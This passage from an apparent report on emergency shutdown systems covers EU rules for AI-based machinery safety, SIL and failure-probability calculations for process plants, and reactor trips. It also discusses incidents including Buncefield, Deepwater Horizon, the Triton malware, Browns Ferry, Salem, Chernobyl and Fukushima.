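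BEUC, the European consumer organisation, objected that the deal removed critical AI systems from the rules and allowed delegated acts that could undermine existing safeguards, Bracy reported. The trade unions made a fuller case in Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers*, published in August 2026. They describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. The emergency brake does not engage, and the driver has to stop the forklift. In their example, no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. The unions say that the change leaves the rules for machinery unsettled until 2028, and that standards cannot create a protection the law does not contain.

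The complaint about limbo is only partly right. The Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's direct rules for AI in other regulated products to 2 August 2028, so they would not have applied to machinery any sooner if it had stayed in Section A. The Machinery Regulation's rules on learning systems start in January 2027. The main risk is that the Commission delivers something late or weak, because the AI Act no longer provides a fallback for machinery. In August, the unions were still asking for a timetable and milestones.

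They also fear that a narrower definition of "safety component" would let systems such as AI-supported braking escape the high-risk category. Under the Omnibus, AI intended solely for user assistance or convenience does not count as performing a safety function, and the provider determines the intended purpose. A firm might therefore try to sell a pedestrian detector as a driver aid. But the definition still includes any component whose failure endangers people, which should cover the forklift's brake.

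Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers may use the AI Act's standards to show that they comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) lists only one published standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems. That standard does not specify how reliably a robot must detect people. The Commission asked for machinery standards on AI safety features in January 2025. Three months later, according to the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025), the standards bodies' representative knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI, possibly because few machines yet used it for safety.

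The guide is also behind. In April 2026, the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) recorded a "wide variety of positions" on AI safety functions, and IBF Solutions reports that the guide's drafters still had not fully agreed on a text by October. However, the Commission's expert group endorsed the chapter on corruption on 5 November.

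Industry associations wanted to delay notified-body checks of AI safety functions until at least 24 months after the guide covered the subject. ETUC objected that nobody knew when the guide would do so, and that notified bodies can qualify without harmonised standards by showing that their staff are competent and trying out their procedures on test models. The Omnibus's explanation of its machinery changes includes no such delay, so from January notified bodies will have to judge learning safety functions against the Regulation's text and the state of the art.

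## Automatic emergency shutdown in chemical, oil and gas plants

In a refinery or chemical plant, the danger is often inside a closed vessel where nobody can see it. If a cooling pump fails, the pressure in a reactor may pass its limit while the operator is still working out which of a dozen alarms matters. These plants also have manual stop buttons, but for their worst hazards they rely on trips, which are automatic shutdowns carried out by a safety instrumented system.

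### A separate system for stopping

A safety instrumented system consists of sensors, a logic solver and final elements. The sensors measure conditions such as pressure or level. The logic solver, usually a specially built computer, compares each reading with a limit. If the reading is beyond the limit, the final elements, mostly valves, bring the process to a safe state.

*Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of Norwegian university lecture slides by Lundteigen and Rausand, uses a storage tank as an example. The tank's normal control system regulates how fast it fills. If that system opens the filling valve by mistake, the tank may overflow, so a separate level sensor, logic solver and valve are installed only to prevent overfilling. Sharing one sensor between the two systems would be cheaper, but if it stuck at half full, the control system would keep filling the tank until it overflowed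 and the shutdown system would not detect the problem.

Most shutdown valves are fail-safe. Compressed air holds the valve open against a spring, and an electric current keeps the air in place. To trip the valve, the logic solver cuts the current, which releases the air and lets the spring close the valve. Losing power or air has the same effect. After a trip, the valve stays closed until someone resets it. Closing the inlet is enough to make a petrol tank safe, but a reactor whose contents generate heat may still need cooling after the feed stops.

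An operator who responds to an alarm can also count as a safeguard, within limits. The British workplace safety regulator, HSE, sets the limit in *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions in the Chemical, Oil & Gas, and Specialist Industries*. If a firm relies on an alarm and the operator's response to reduce a risk by more than a factor of 10, HSE classifies the alarm function as a safety instrumented system.

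### How a hazard study sets the SIL

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for safety systems built from electrical, electronic or programmable parts. IEC 61511 applies the same approach to the process industries. Both divide the required reliability into four safety integrity levels rather than prescribing particular sensors or valves. *TPK4120*, a lecture summary (Vatn, 2022), sets out the levels for functions that rarely have to act as follows.

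| SIL | Average probability of failure on demand | Worst case allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 1 failure in 10 demands |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 10,000 |

A demand is an event, such as rising pressure, that requires the function to act. If demands occur more than about once a year, engineers use the number of dangerous failures per hour instead.

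The required level comes from a hazard study. Engineers and operators go through the plant section by section and ask what would happen if, say, a flow were too high or the cooling stopped. For each serious accident, they estimate how often it would happen without the trip and compare that with how often the company will accept it.

Suppose the control system on a petrol tank would overfill it once in 10 years, and an operator who hears an alarm prevents nine out of ten of these overflows. The trip then faces a demand once in 100 years. If the company accepts an overflow no more than once in 30,000 years, the trip's probability of failure on demand must not exceed

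(1/30,000) ÷ (1/10 × 1/10) = 3.3 × 10⁻³,

or one failure in 300 demands, which is in SIL 2.

All of these inputs are estimates, and multiplying them is valid only if the safeguards are independent. If the alarm reads the same gauge as the control system, a stuck gauge also keeps the alarm from sounding. The trip is then needed once every 10 years, and the requirement tightens to 3.3 × 10⁻⁴, which is SIL 3. Few process plants need SIL 3 functions, and engineers usually treat a SIL 4 result as a reason to redesign the process.

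### Which laws make the standards binding

The main laws on major chemical hazards leave SILs to the standards. In the United States, OSHA's rule on process safety management covers workplaces with large quantities of highly hazardous chemicals. Employers must inspect and test process equipment in line with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices" (RAGAGEP). *RAGAGEP in Process Safety Management Enforcement* (2016) sets out OSHA's policy for enforcing this requirement.

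OSHA (2000) confirmed in an interpretation letter that this duty includes safety instrumented systems. An employer that documented that it would follow S84.01, the American standard at the time, and then met all the requirements of the standard and the rule would be in compliance. Control Global, a trade magazine, reported that OSHA later accepted the American version of IEC 61511 as good practice too. Interpretation letters cannot create new obligations, so the standard is an accepted way to comply, not a law.

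In April 2004, an explosion killed five workers at a Formosa Plastics plant in Illiopolis, Illinois. OSHA cited the company partly for not documenting that control computers installed before 1997 complied with good practice such as S84.01, according to Control Global's *ANSI/ISA standard affects existing SISs*.

The European Union's Seveso III Directive of 2012 is named after an Italian town that a chemical release contaminated in 1976. It requires operators of hazardous sites to take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents, and operators of the most hazardous sites must also submit a safety report. Member states must themselves prohibit the use of any site, or part of one, whose preventive measures are seriously deficient.

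Britain implemented the Seveso directives through its Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) regulations and kept those regulations after leaving the EU. HSE's *Guidance for retrospective application* recognises IEC 61511 as relevant good practice for judging whether a firm complies with the law. HSE's *Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports* lets inspectors accept an equivalent standard, including a company's own, but requires the safety report to show a direct link between each safety instrumented system and the hazard it guards against.

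An automatic trip acts unless it is broken or someone has disabled it, so having a stop mostly ensures that it is used. The more important duty is to keep it working. OSHA's rule also requires employers to have written procedures for shutdowns by people, stating when an emergency shutdown is required and who is responsible for it.

### Calculating the probability of failure on demand

A shutdown valve may stay open for a year and seize in that position without anyone noticing. Built-in diagnostics find some faults within moments, but others stay hidden until a shutdown is needed or a proof test reveals them. In a proof test, a technician might simulate a high level at the sensor and check that the valve closes.

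Let λ be the rate of dangerous failures that the diagnostics miss and T the time between proof tests. If λT is small, the chance that a single channel has failed by time t after a test is about λt. It rises from zero just after one test to λT just before the next, so the average is λT/2. With λ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and a test once a year (T = 8,760 hours),

λT/2 = 2 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 8.8 × 10⁻³.

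The channel would fail on about one demand in 114. On average, it is out of action for 77 hours a year without anyone knowing. For the same λ and T, Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that about 56 annual tests pass before the first failure, so a technician looking after one such device may never see it fail. A site with 25 such devices can expect testing to find a failure about every two years. If nobody tested the channel for ten years, its average probability of failing on demand over that time would be about 8%.

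Designers can add a second channel and let either one trip the plant, which is called a one-out-of-two arrangement. It fails only if both channels have failed. The probability of that is about (λt)² at time t and averages (λT)²/3 over the test interval T. This is a third more than the square of the single-channel average, λT/2, because the probability of having failed peaks for both channels at the same time, just before the test.

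In a two-out-of-three arrangement, the plant trips when at least two of three channels signal danger, so the failure of any two channels disables the trip. Three channels make three pairs, each contributing (λT)²/3, so the total is (λT)².

These formulas treat the failures as independent, but a technician may miscalibrate every sensor, or the same sludge may block them all. The usual model assigns a fraction β of the failures to such common causes and treats them as one extra component whose failure disables the whole group, which adds βλT/2. With β = 10%, the results are as follows.

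| Arrangement | Independent failures | Common-cause failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | λT/2 = 8.8 × 10⁻³ | – | 8.8 × 10⁻³ |
| One-out-of-two | (λT)²/3 = 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | βλT/2 = 8.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Two-out-of-three | (λT)² = 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | βλT/2 = 8.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻³ |

(Strictly, the independent terms should use (1 − β)λ, which lowers the totals by a few per cent.)

Both redundant designs would comfortably meet the SIL 3 limit if there were no common-cause failures. When these are included, one-out-of-two only just meets it, and two-out-of-three falls in SIL 2, the same band as a single channel. The common-cause term makes up about 90% of the total for one-out-of-two and about three quarters for two-out-of-three. Adding a third identical sensor to the one-out-of-two design, so that any one of the three could trip the plant, would cut the independent term to about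 10⁻⁶ but leave the total near 8.8 × 10⁻⁴.

That last figure is probably too pessimistic, because the simple model assumes that every common-cause failure disables all the channels. A method from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, described by Vatn, corrects for this. It halves the common-cause term when any one of three channels can trip the plant, but doubles it when two of the three are needed.

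Reducing β usually helps more than adding identical parts. A designer can reduce it by combining a float switch with a radar gauge, or by having different technicians maintain each channel. More frequent tests also help, since halving T halves the common-cause term. Testing two channels half an interval apart reduces the independent term by 38%, but reduces the total by only about 4% in this example. The larger benefit is that a technician who finds a fault in one channel can then check the other for the same fault, months before its own test is due.

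A shutdown system's probability of failure is the sum of the failure probabilities of its sensors, logic solver and valves. Suppose the petrol tank has three sensors voting two-out-of-three, a logic solver at 10⁻⁴ and a single valve at 8.8 × 10⁻³. The total is about 10⁻², three times the limit set in the hazard study. The valve accounts for almost nine tenths of the total. With two valves, either of which can stop the flow, the total falls to 2.3 × 10⁻³, which is within the limit.

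The full formulas in IEC 61508, which the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) reproduces, also include detected failures and repair times. In one example from Lundteigen and Rausand, a plant keeps running for a month with both channels disconnected whenever either needs repair, which adds 1.46 × 10⁻³ to the probability of failure. Hidden independent failures add only 2.56 × 10⁻⁵. But these calculations cover only random hardware failures. As Vatn points out, IEC 61508 does not quantify systematic failures, such as design errors, though SINTEF tries to with its method.

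### Why two out of three

A false trip can halt a refinery's production for days, and restarting is one of the more dangerous plant operations. Suppose each sensor falsely signals danger once in 10 years. In a one-out-of-two system, either of two sensors can shut the plant down, so a false trip happens about every five years.

With two-out-of-three voting, one false signal only raises an alarm. If technicians repair the sensor within a day, two independent false signals would coincide about once in 6,000 years. Common causes again set the practical limit, because if a tenth of false signals affect all the sensors together, the plant trips spuriously about once a century.

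Two-out-of-three is therefore slightly worse than one-out-of-two at responding to real danger, but far better at avoiding false trips. It reduces both errors compared with a single channel, but needs two more sensors. Technicians can also take one sensor out for testing while the other two maintain protection. Reactor protection systems use similar voting.

### Buncefield

On the night of 10 December 2005, Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot near Hemel Hempstead in England was filling with petrol from a pipeline. At 3:05 a.m. its gauge stuck, and the control room screen kept showing the same level. The gauge's three alarms depended on that reading, so none sounded. An independent high-level switch should then have closed the pipeline valves, but it didn't respond either.

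At Buncefield, petrol began to spill from a tank's roof vents at 5:37. More than 250,000 litres had escaped by 6:01, when someone pressed the fire alarm button. This started the firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the vapour. The explosion injured more than 40 people, and the fire burned for five days. This account comes from *Buncefield*, by the COMAH Competent Authority, the regulators who investigated.

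Technicians tested the switch by raising a lever, which simulated a full tank, and then returning it to the horizontal. The lever could also drop below the horizontal, a position meant for tanks where the switch detects low levels. On Tank 912, that position disabled the switch. A padlock was meant to hold the lever horizontal, but the manufacturer had not told the installer's staff what it was for. They apparently thought it was only there to prevent tampering, and left it off.

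The formula λT/2 is valid only if every test leaves the equipment working. At Buncefield, a test could leave the lever down, raising the probability of failure on demand to 1, and more frequent testing would have created more chances for this to happen. Technicians therefore need to check both how a safety device responds during a test and the state they leave it in. The manufacturer later added a pin that stops the lever from dropping.

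The switch and the gauge were separate instruments, but the same contractor installed the switch and maintained the gauge. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, about once a week, and the site had no reliable record of these faults. Management did not consider what it meant to have an unreliable gauge and an inoperable switch on the same tank. Another busy petrol tank had run for at least nine months without a high-level switch. The single channel in the worked example would take more than 80 years to accumulate that much time out of action.

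Software could have detected that the level reading stayed constant while petrol was flowing in. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) found that the gauge system could compare expected and actual movements and raise an alarm, but that apparently nobody had set this up correctly for Tank 912. The COMAH Competent Authority describes a similar alarm as a feature of later versions of the system.

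The supervisors' screen also had a red emergency stop button that was meant to close the valves on all the tanks. Nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors didn't know that. For two of the three incoming pipelines, the remaining ways to stop the flow were the high-level switches, a telephone call to another terminal and a manual call point on the neighbouring site.

Hertfordshire Oil Storage, which operated the site, was convicted of failing to take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents. Prosecutors could use this general duty without a specific rule about padlocks. According to HSE's *Buncefield response*, five companies had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs. The switch's manufacturer and the contractor were fined £1,000 each.

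### Deepwater Horizon

The Deepwater Horizon was a drilling rig working for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. On 20 April 2010, oil and gas escaped from its well and exploded, killing 11 people. A blowout preventer, a stack of valves and rams on the seabed, should have sealed the well but didn't. The US Chemical Safety Board analysed why in *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014).

The manual controls depended on the crew noticing the danger. According to the board's simulation, oil and gas began entering the well at about 8:51 p.m. The crew first tried to close the preventer at about 9:43, but the seal leaked. At about 9:47 they closed another ram, which sealed the well, but gas already above it reached the rig and exploded two minutes later. Someone then pressed the emergency disconnect button on the bridge, but this had no apparent effect.

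The preventer also had an automatic function called the deadman. It acted when the seabed equipment had lost power and communications from the rig, communication between its two control pods, and hydraulic pressure. It would then close the blind shear ram, a pair of blades that cut the drillpipe and seal the well. Each pod had two computers, and any one of the four should have been enough to trigger the closure.

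In the blue pod, faulty wiring had probably drained a battery that both computers needed to open their valves. In the yellow pod, someone had miswired the critical valve so that its two coils, meant to back each other up, pulled in opposite directions. With both coils on, the valve would probably have stayed closed. But another battery, which one of the computers needed to send its command, was probably flat, so only one coil switched on and the valve opened.

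A test that switched on the coils one at a time would not have found the miswiring. In later trials, the valve always opened with one coil on, but stayed closed in all but one trial with both on. A proof test therefore has to reproduce the conditions of a real emergency. At the time, neither US regulations nor recommended industry practice required any test of the deadman, and the crew's weekly tests covered the parts used in daily drilling. The CSB warned that the tests introduced after the accident could still miss these faults.

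The four computers were also less independent than they looked, because the two in each pod shared a battery. The deadman was only partly fail-safe. Losing contact with the rig triggered it, but it needed stored electricity and hydraulic pressure to act, whereas a spring-loaded valve closes when it loses power.

In the board's most likely account, the ram did close, but the drillpipe had buckled and was off-centre, so the blades punctured it without cutting it through. The puncture reopened a well the crew had sealed minutes earlier. Other investigations reached different conclusions about when the ram closed. For the rest of its drilling, the rig had used thicker pipe than the pipe in the preventer that day, and the ram could not reliably have cut the thicker pipe even if it had been centred. A test of the batteries and valves would not have revealed that limit.

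### Triton

In 2017, attackers installed malware known as Triton on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. It gave them remote control of these controllers, which were meant to shut the plant down in an emergency. The US government has attributed Triton to a Russian state research institute. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), the malware could have led to physical damage and deaths if the plant had entered an unsafe condition and the controllers had failed to respond.

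The plant survived because of bugs in the malware. Several controllers detected an anomaly and brought the plant to a safe state, although the process was not in danger. Investigators looking into the shutdown then found the intruders. Operators who treat such shutdowns as a nuisance and restart without investigating could miss a similar attack.

Redundancy offers little protection here because an attacker can alter every controller that runs the same software. The values of λ and β describe accidental faults, so they don't account for this. The attackers reached the safety system through the company's office and plant networks, so intruders may be able to reach even a safety system with its own sensors and valves by the same route as the plant's other systems.

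The FBI therefore recommends that plants put safety systems on isolated networks, send their data to other applications only over one-way links, and keep the controllers in locked cabinets. The controllers have a physical key switch that permits changes to their program. The FBI advises plants to audit the keys and to show operators an alarm whenever the switch is in the programming position. The manufacturer fixed the vulnerability in 2018, but plants were still using older versions when the FBI issued its warning four years later.

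## Reactor trips in nuclear power plants

Nuclear reactors have automatic trips much like those in chemical plants. A reactor trip, which engineers often call a scram, ends the chain reaction within seconds. The fuel keeps producing heat long afterwards, so a reactor still needs cooling even after it has shut down correctly.

In the core, neutrons split uranium atoms, and each split releases more neutrons that can split further atoms. Control rods absorb neutrons, and the chain reaction dies out when enough rods are in the core. Reactivity describes the balance between neutron production and loss. Power rises when reactivity is positive and falls when it is negative.

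### How the rods get in

In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, electromagnetic drives hold the control rods above the core. Current reaches the drives through two circuit breakers in series. If either breaker opens, the drives release the rods, which fall into the core under their own weight.

In a boiling water reactor the rods enter from below, so they have to be driven in against gravity. *Summary of the AEOD Analysis and Evaluation of Browns Ferry Unit 3* (Lanik, 1981), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes a typical arrangement. Each rod has its own tank of water under high pressure. Electrically powered pilot valves supply the compressed air that keeps the rod's scram valves shut. When the protection system cuts the current, the air escapes, the scram valves open, and the water drives the rod up into the core. A rod is normally 90% inserted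 within three seconds.

Both designs trip on loss of power. The boiling water design also needs stored pressure behind each rod and an empty space for the water that the rod's piston pushes out.

Sensors measure the neutron level, pressure, coolant flow and water level, usually in several channels with voting, as in chemical plants. A common arrangement has four channels and trips the reactor when two of them read past the trip limit. Operators can also trip it from the control room at any time.

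### The General Design Criteria

US reactor designs must meet the General Design Criteria in Appendix A to Part 50 of the federal energy regulations. Criteria 20 to 29 cover protection and reactivity control.

| Criterion | What the design must do |
|---|---|
| 20 | Act automatically before an expected disturbance takes the fuel past its limits, and detect accidents and start the systems that deal with them |
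| 21 | Keep protecting the reactor after any single failure, and allow tests of each channel while the reactor runs |
| 22 | Prevent natural events, maintenance, testing or accident conditions from disabling the protection, using diverse equipment as far as practical |
| 23 | Fail into a safe state, or another state that the designer has shown to be acceptable, on disconnection, loss of power or air, or exposure to conditions such as fire or steam |
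| 24 | Separate protection from control, so that a fault in a shared part leaves a complete protection system |
| 25 | Protect the fuel against any single malfunction of the reactivity controls, such as an accidental withdrawal of rods |
| 26 | Provide two independent ways of controlling reactivity that work on different principles, one of them with rods |
| 27 | Keep the core coolable in an accident, with a margin for stuck rods |
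| 28 | Limit how much and how fast an accident can raise reactivity |
| 29 | Make it extremely probable that these systems work when an expected disturbance occurs |

Criterion 24 exists for the same reason as the separate overfill sensor on a storage tank. The criterion allows shared parts only if the protection system would still meet all its requirements after those parts failed.

The criteria are less definite about common-cause failures, in which redundant parts fail simultaneously. The introduction to *Appendix A to Part 50*, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, lists these failures among the matters that still lack suitably defined requirements, although designers must consider them.

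The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a similar design standard, SSR-2/1, which requires a fail-safe protection system that can override unsafe actions of the control system. It also requires at least two diverse and independent shutdown systems. That goes somewhat further than Criterion 26, which accepts a second system that handles only slow, planned changes in power.

The criteria concern what a plant can do. Another US rule, section 50.36, requires the operator to shut down a reactor that exceeds one of its safety limits, and forbids restarting it without the NRC's authorisation.

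### Browns Ferry

On 28 June 1980, operators at Browns Ferry Unit 3 in Alabama were shutting the reactor down for maintenance. They pressed the scram buttons at about a third of full power, which was a routine step. According to NRC's *Bulletin 80-17* (1980), 76 of the 185 control rods did not go in fully, all of them on the east side of the core. After a second scram, 59 rods were still partly out, and 47 remained so after a third. The fourth scram inserted the rest, about a quarter of an hour after the first.

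The electrical part had worked and the valves had opened, but the pipes that receive water from the rod drives were already mostly full on the east side. This left little room for the water that the pistons had to push out. Lanik estimated that about 150 litres of space remained. The 90 or so drives on that side needed about 260 litres for a full stroke, not counting leakage past their seals.

As a safeguard against this, four level switches were supposed to trip the reactor before the pipes filled. But the switches were in a separate tank on the west side, and water from the east had to reach them through roughly 46 metres of narrow pipe with a total fall of about half a metre. The tank could drain faster than this water arrived, so it could stay nearly empty while the east pipes filled. Lanik also found that a single blockage on the west side could fill both sets of pipes and disable every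 rod.

Nobody established for certain why the water had collected, but the most likely cause was a blocked drain or vent. The investigation also found a second fault, which had not yet caused an accident. The design was fail-safe against a sudden loss of compressed air, which scrams the reactor, but not against a partial loss. If the pressure only dropped partway, the scram valves could drift slightly open and let water leak into the discharge pipes without moving the rods. Within a few minutes the pipes might be too full for a scram. The NRC ordered plants to install an automatic scram on low air pressure, and had them move the level measurement to where the water would collect.

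### Salem

The reactor trip breakers at Salem Unit 1 in New Jersey failed to open twice within four days. On 22 February 1983, with the reactor at 20% power, the water level in its steam generators dropped and the protection system sent a trip signal, but neither breaker opened. An operator, watching the level fall, tripped the reactor by hand about three seconds later. On 25 February, at 12% power, both breakers failed again, and 25 seconds passed before the manual trip. The times come from NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*.

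Each breaker had two devices that could open it. The undervoltage attachment was designed to release a latch when it lost current, so it was fail-safe. The shunt trip needed current to act. The automatic signal went only to the undervoltage attachments, which failed because their latches had jammed, a fault that cutting the current could not overcome. The manual control operated both devices, and the shunt trips opened the breakers, although they were not fail-safe.

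The operators restarted the reactor after the first event without knowing that the automatic trip had failed. *Salem Restart Evaluation* (Dircks, 1983) reports that the company discovered the failure on 26 February, when the NRC's questions led it to re-examine a computer printout. Nobody had done preventive maintenance on the breakers since they were installed. After a breaker failed at Unit 2 in January, technicians had cleaned and lubricated the attachments at Unit 1, but the work orders classed the job as unrelated to safety, which exempted it from quality checks.

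Testing had not revealed the fault, and may have made it worse. Staff exercised the breakers every week through the shunt trip, which the automatic system did not use, but tested each breaker through its undervoltage attachment only once every two months. Dircks attributes the failure mainly to wear, hastened by poor lubrication and maintenance, and lists frequent operation as a possible contributor. Both breakers had worked in real trips on 20 February, two days before they failed.

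The NRC later estimated that each event had a 2.3 × 10⁻³ chance, or about 1 in 430, of leading to core damage. The calculation used a one-in-ten chance that operators would fail to trip the reactor by hand. The model did not account for the low power level, so the estimate may be too high. The agency fined the owners $850,000, its largest fine at the time, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106*.

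NRC's *Issue 75* lists what the agency then required of the industry. Reactors with breakers like Salem's had to connect the automatic signal to the shunt trip as well. All plants had to test the diverse trip features separately while running, and check equipment after maintenance before relying on it again. They also needed a procedure for analysing every unplanned shutdown and deciding when a restart was safe. A latch on a conveyor button likewise makes someone check before the machine moves, but at Salem the stop function itself needed checking.

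### Backups for a failed trip

In June 1984 the NRC adopted section 50.62 of its regulations, *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events*. An anticipated transient is a disturbance that can be expected during a plant's life, such as a loss of the water supply to the steam generators. The rule covers the case in which one occurs and the trip system then fails.

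Every pressurised water reactor must have separate equipment that automatically starts the backup water supply to the steam generators and trips the turbine. Both steps help the steam generators keep carrying heat away, but neither stops the chain reaction. Reactors made by Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox also need a second scram system, but Westinghouse reactors such as Salem do not. The Westinghouse reactors generally have more capacity to relieve pressure, so they tolerate a failed trip better.

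Boiling water reactors need three things:

- a second way of venting the air that holds the scram valves shut;
- an automatic trip of the pumps that circulate water through the core, which leaves more steam there and so lowers the power;
- a system that injects a boron solution, which absorbs neutrons without any help from the rods.

At Browns Ferry, the boron would have worked, but the second venting system would not have helped, because it drives the same rods and discharges into the same pipes.

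The backup rod and feedwater systems must be diverse from the main system and independent of it, starting at "sensor output". A backup may therefore share the main system's sensors, and a fault common to those sensors could disable both.

Automatic equipment is needed because operators have so little time to act. The NRC's 2003 review, *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Anticipated Transient Without Scram Rule*, reports calculations showing that the pressure in a pressurised water reactor would exceed an important stress limit in 47, 70 or 100 seconds if nobody acted, depending on the manufacturer. In the worst case for a boiling water reactor, operators would have about two minutes to start boron injection. The analysis behind the rule assumed an error rate of 5% to 50% for such actions.

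The NRC concluded that the rule had reduced the risk at a reasonable cost. No trip system had failed completely since 1984. Automatic scrams had also fallen from about four per reactor per year in 1983 to about one every two years since 1997, which alone cut the number of occasions when a trip could fail by a factor of eight.

It is harder to say how reliable the trips are. The review gives a range from 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ for the probability of failure on demand, a factor of about 30. Operating experience will not narrow this range soon, because a hundred reactors, each with one automatic scram every two years, produce only 50 demands a year. If the true probability were 10⁻⁵, there would be one failure every 2,000 years on average. The estimates therefore depend on models built from component failure rates, which can omit causes of failure that nobody has anticipated, as with the water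 at Browns Ferry.

### Chernobyl

At Chernobyl, the shutdown command probably helped to destroy the reactor. On 26 April 1986, the staff of Unit 4 were running a test at low power with almost all the control rods withdrawn. According to NEI Magazine, an operator pressed the trip button at 01:23:40, and signals of a runaway rise in power followed three seconds later.

Inserting the control rods at Chernobyl could raise reactivity because of the rods' shape. Most rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part, which kept water out of the channel while the rod was withdrawn. Graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, so this made the rods more effective in normal running. According to *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by the IAEA's safety advisory group that is also known as INSAG-7, a fully withdrawn rod left 1.25 metres of water at the bottom of the core, below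 the graphite. When the rod started down, the graphite pushed this water out and reactivity in the lower part of the core rose, an effect the group calls a positive scram.

Full insertion took 18 seconds. At a steady speed over the core's seven-metre height, a rod would have pushed out those 1.25 metres of water in about three seconds, which fits the recorded times.

The effect would have mattered less if the reactor had been in a different state. Boiling in this type of core could raise reactivity, because steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water. More power then made more steam, which raised power further. With so few rods in the core, this feedback was strong, and the upper and lower halves were behaving almost like separate reactors. US Criterion 11 requires the opposite, that a core's immediate feedback tend to counteract a rapid rise in reactivity.

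The IAEA group thought that falling coolant flow had probably started the rise in power and that the rods were probably "a decisive contributory factor", but that the cause might never be known for certain. For the group, it was enough that the fault in the rods existed and could have caused the accident. Engineers had found the fault in 1983 at Ignalina, a plant of the same type in Lithuania. The chief designer informed the other plants and promised changes to the rods, but made none. Many people believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise.

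Before the accident, the staff had blocked a trip that would have shut the reactor down when the turbine stopped. In 1986 the advisory group wrote that this trip would have saved the reactor. It withdrew the statement in 1992 because an earlier trip might have just destroyed the reactor sooner. It also found that plant procedures had required the block at low power.

After the accident, Soviet engineers changed the rods, sped up the scram, added fixed absorbers to weaken the steam feedback and introduced a two-key system for bypassing the protection. ISO's principle that nobody should have to weigh the consequences before pressing a stop button holds only if stopping is safe in every state in which someone might press the button.

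### Heat after the stop

A scram stops the splitting of uranium, but the fragments of atoms already split are radioactive and give off heat as they decay. This decay heat falls quickly at first and then slowly. The Way–Wigner approximation, in one common form, is

P/P₀ = 0.0622 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)],

where P₀ is the power before shutdown, t is the time since shutdown and T is how long the reactor had been running, both in seconds. For a core with a thermal power of 3,000 MW that had run for a year (T ≈ 3.16 × 10⁷ s), ten seconds after the scram

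P = 3,000 × 0.0622 × (0.631 − 0.032) ≈ 112 MW.

| Time since scram | Share of full power | Decay heat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 3.7% | 112 MW |
| 1 hour | 1.0% | 30 MW |
| 1 day | 0.44% | 13 MW |

The formula is rough, and more detailed methods give somewhat higher values. Even so, after a day the core could boil away about 21 tonnes of water an hour if the water were already at boiling point. No control can switch this heat off, so after the rods are inserted, the reactor can reach a safe state only if pumps, water and some way of removing the heat remain available for days or weeks.

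### Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011, a large earthquake struck off the coast of Japan. Three of the six reactors at Fukushima Daiichi were running, and all three scrammed automatically. The plant lost its connection to the grid because of the earthquake, and its emergency diesel generators started. Up to this point the systems had worked as designed.

About 50 minutes later, a tsunami flooded the site. It knocked out 12 of the 13 diesel generators, either directly or by flooding the equipment that cooled them or distributed their power, along with much of the battery power. Having multiple generators protected against mechanical breakdown, but most depended on equipment low enough for one wave to reach. The remaining generator, an air-cooled one at Unit 6, kept Units 5 and 6 supplied. Units 1, 2 and 3 lost their cooling at different times over the next three days, and their cores melted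 with the control rods in place.

Unit 1 also shows how hard it can be to define a fail-safe state. It had a condenser that could cool the reactor without pumps. The control logic was designed to close the condenser's valves if it detected a broken pipe, to keep radioactive steam from escaping, and also if control power was lost. Japan's government investigation committee found that the loss of battery power had triggered this function. Closing the valves is safe when a pipe has burst, but with the pipe intact and no other cooling, it shut off the one system that might have given operators more time.

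Separately from the trip, US rules now require plants to have equipment and plans to keep the core cool after an external event cuts off all alternating-current power (section 50.155).

### Software and diversity

Many newer protection systems use computers instead of relays. Computers can check themselves continuously and drift less than analogue circuits, but a programming error is a common-cause failure that affects every channel running the same program.

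One answer is to build a second system that works on a different principle. Sizewell B in England, which started up in 1995, has a computer-based protection system and a separate one that uses magnetic logic without software. This costs more and leaves the plant with two systems to maintain, either of which can cause a spurious trip.

In the United States, NRC policy since 1993 has required applicants to examine whether a plant could cope with a common-cause software failure during an accident, and to provide a diverse backup where it could not. In 2023 the commissioners allowed applicants to support their applications with risk estimates and measures other than diversity. The policy still normally requires independent displays and manual controls in the control room for the most important safety functions, but applicants may propose an equally safe alternative.

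The NEI, a US nuclear industry association, has written guidance for systems of high safety importance that scores the rigour of their development. The required score depends on how much risk the system must remove. A high score is evidence of careful work, but it cannot give the probability that an undiscovered error remains. IEC 61508 has the same gap for design errors in chemical plants. The NRC is also revising its requirements and has issued a draft guide, *Guidance for the Power, Instrumentation, and Control Portions of Safety Systems*, alongside the rulemaking. Section 50.62 continues to apply whatever technology a plant chooses, so an operator who replaces relays with software must still keep the backup equipment independent of the new trip system.

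## Kill functionality for trading algorithms

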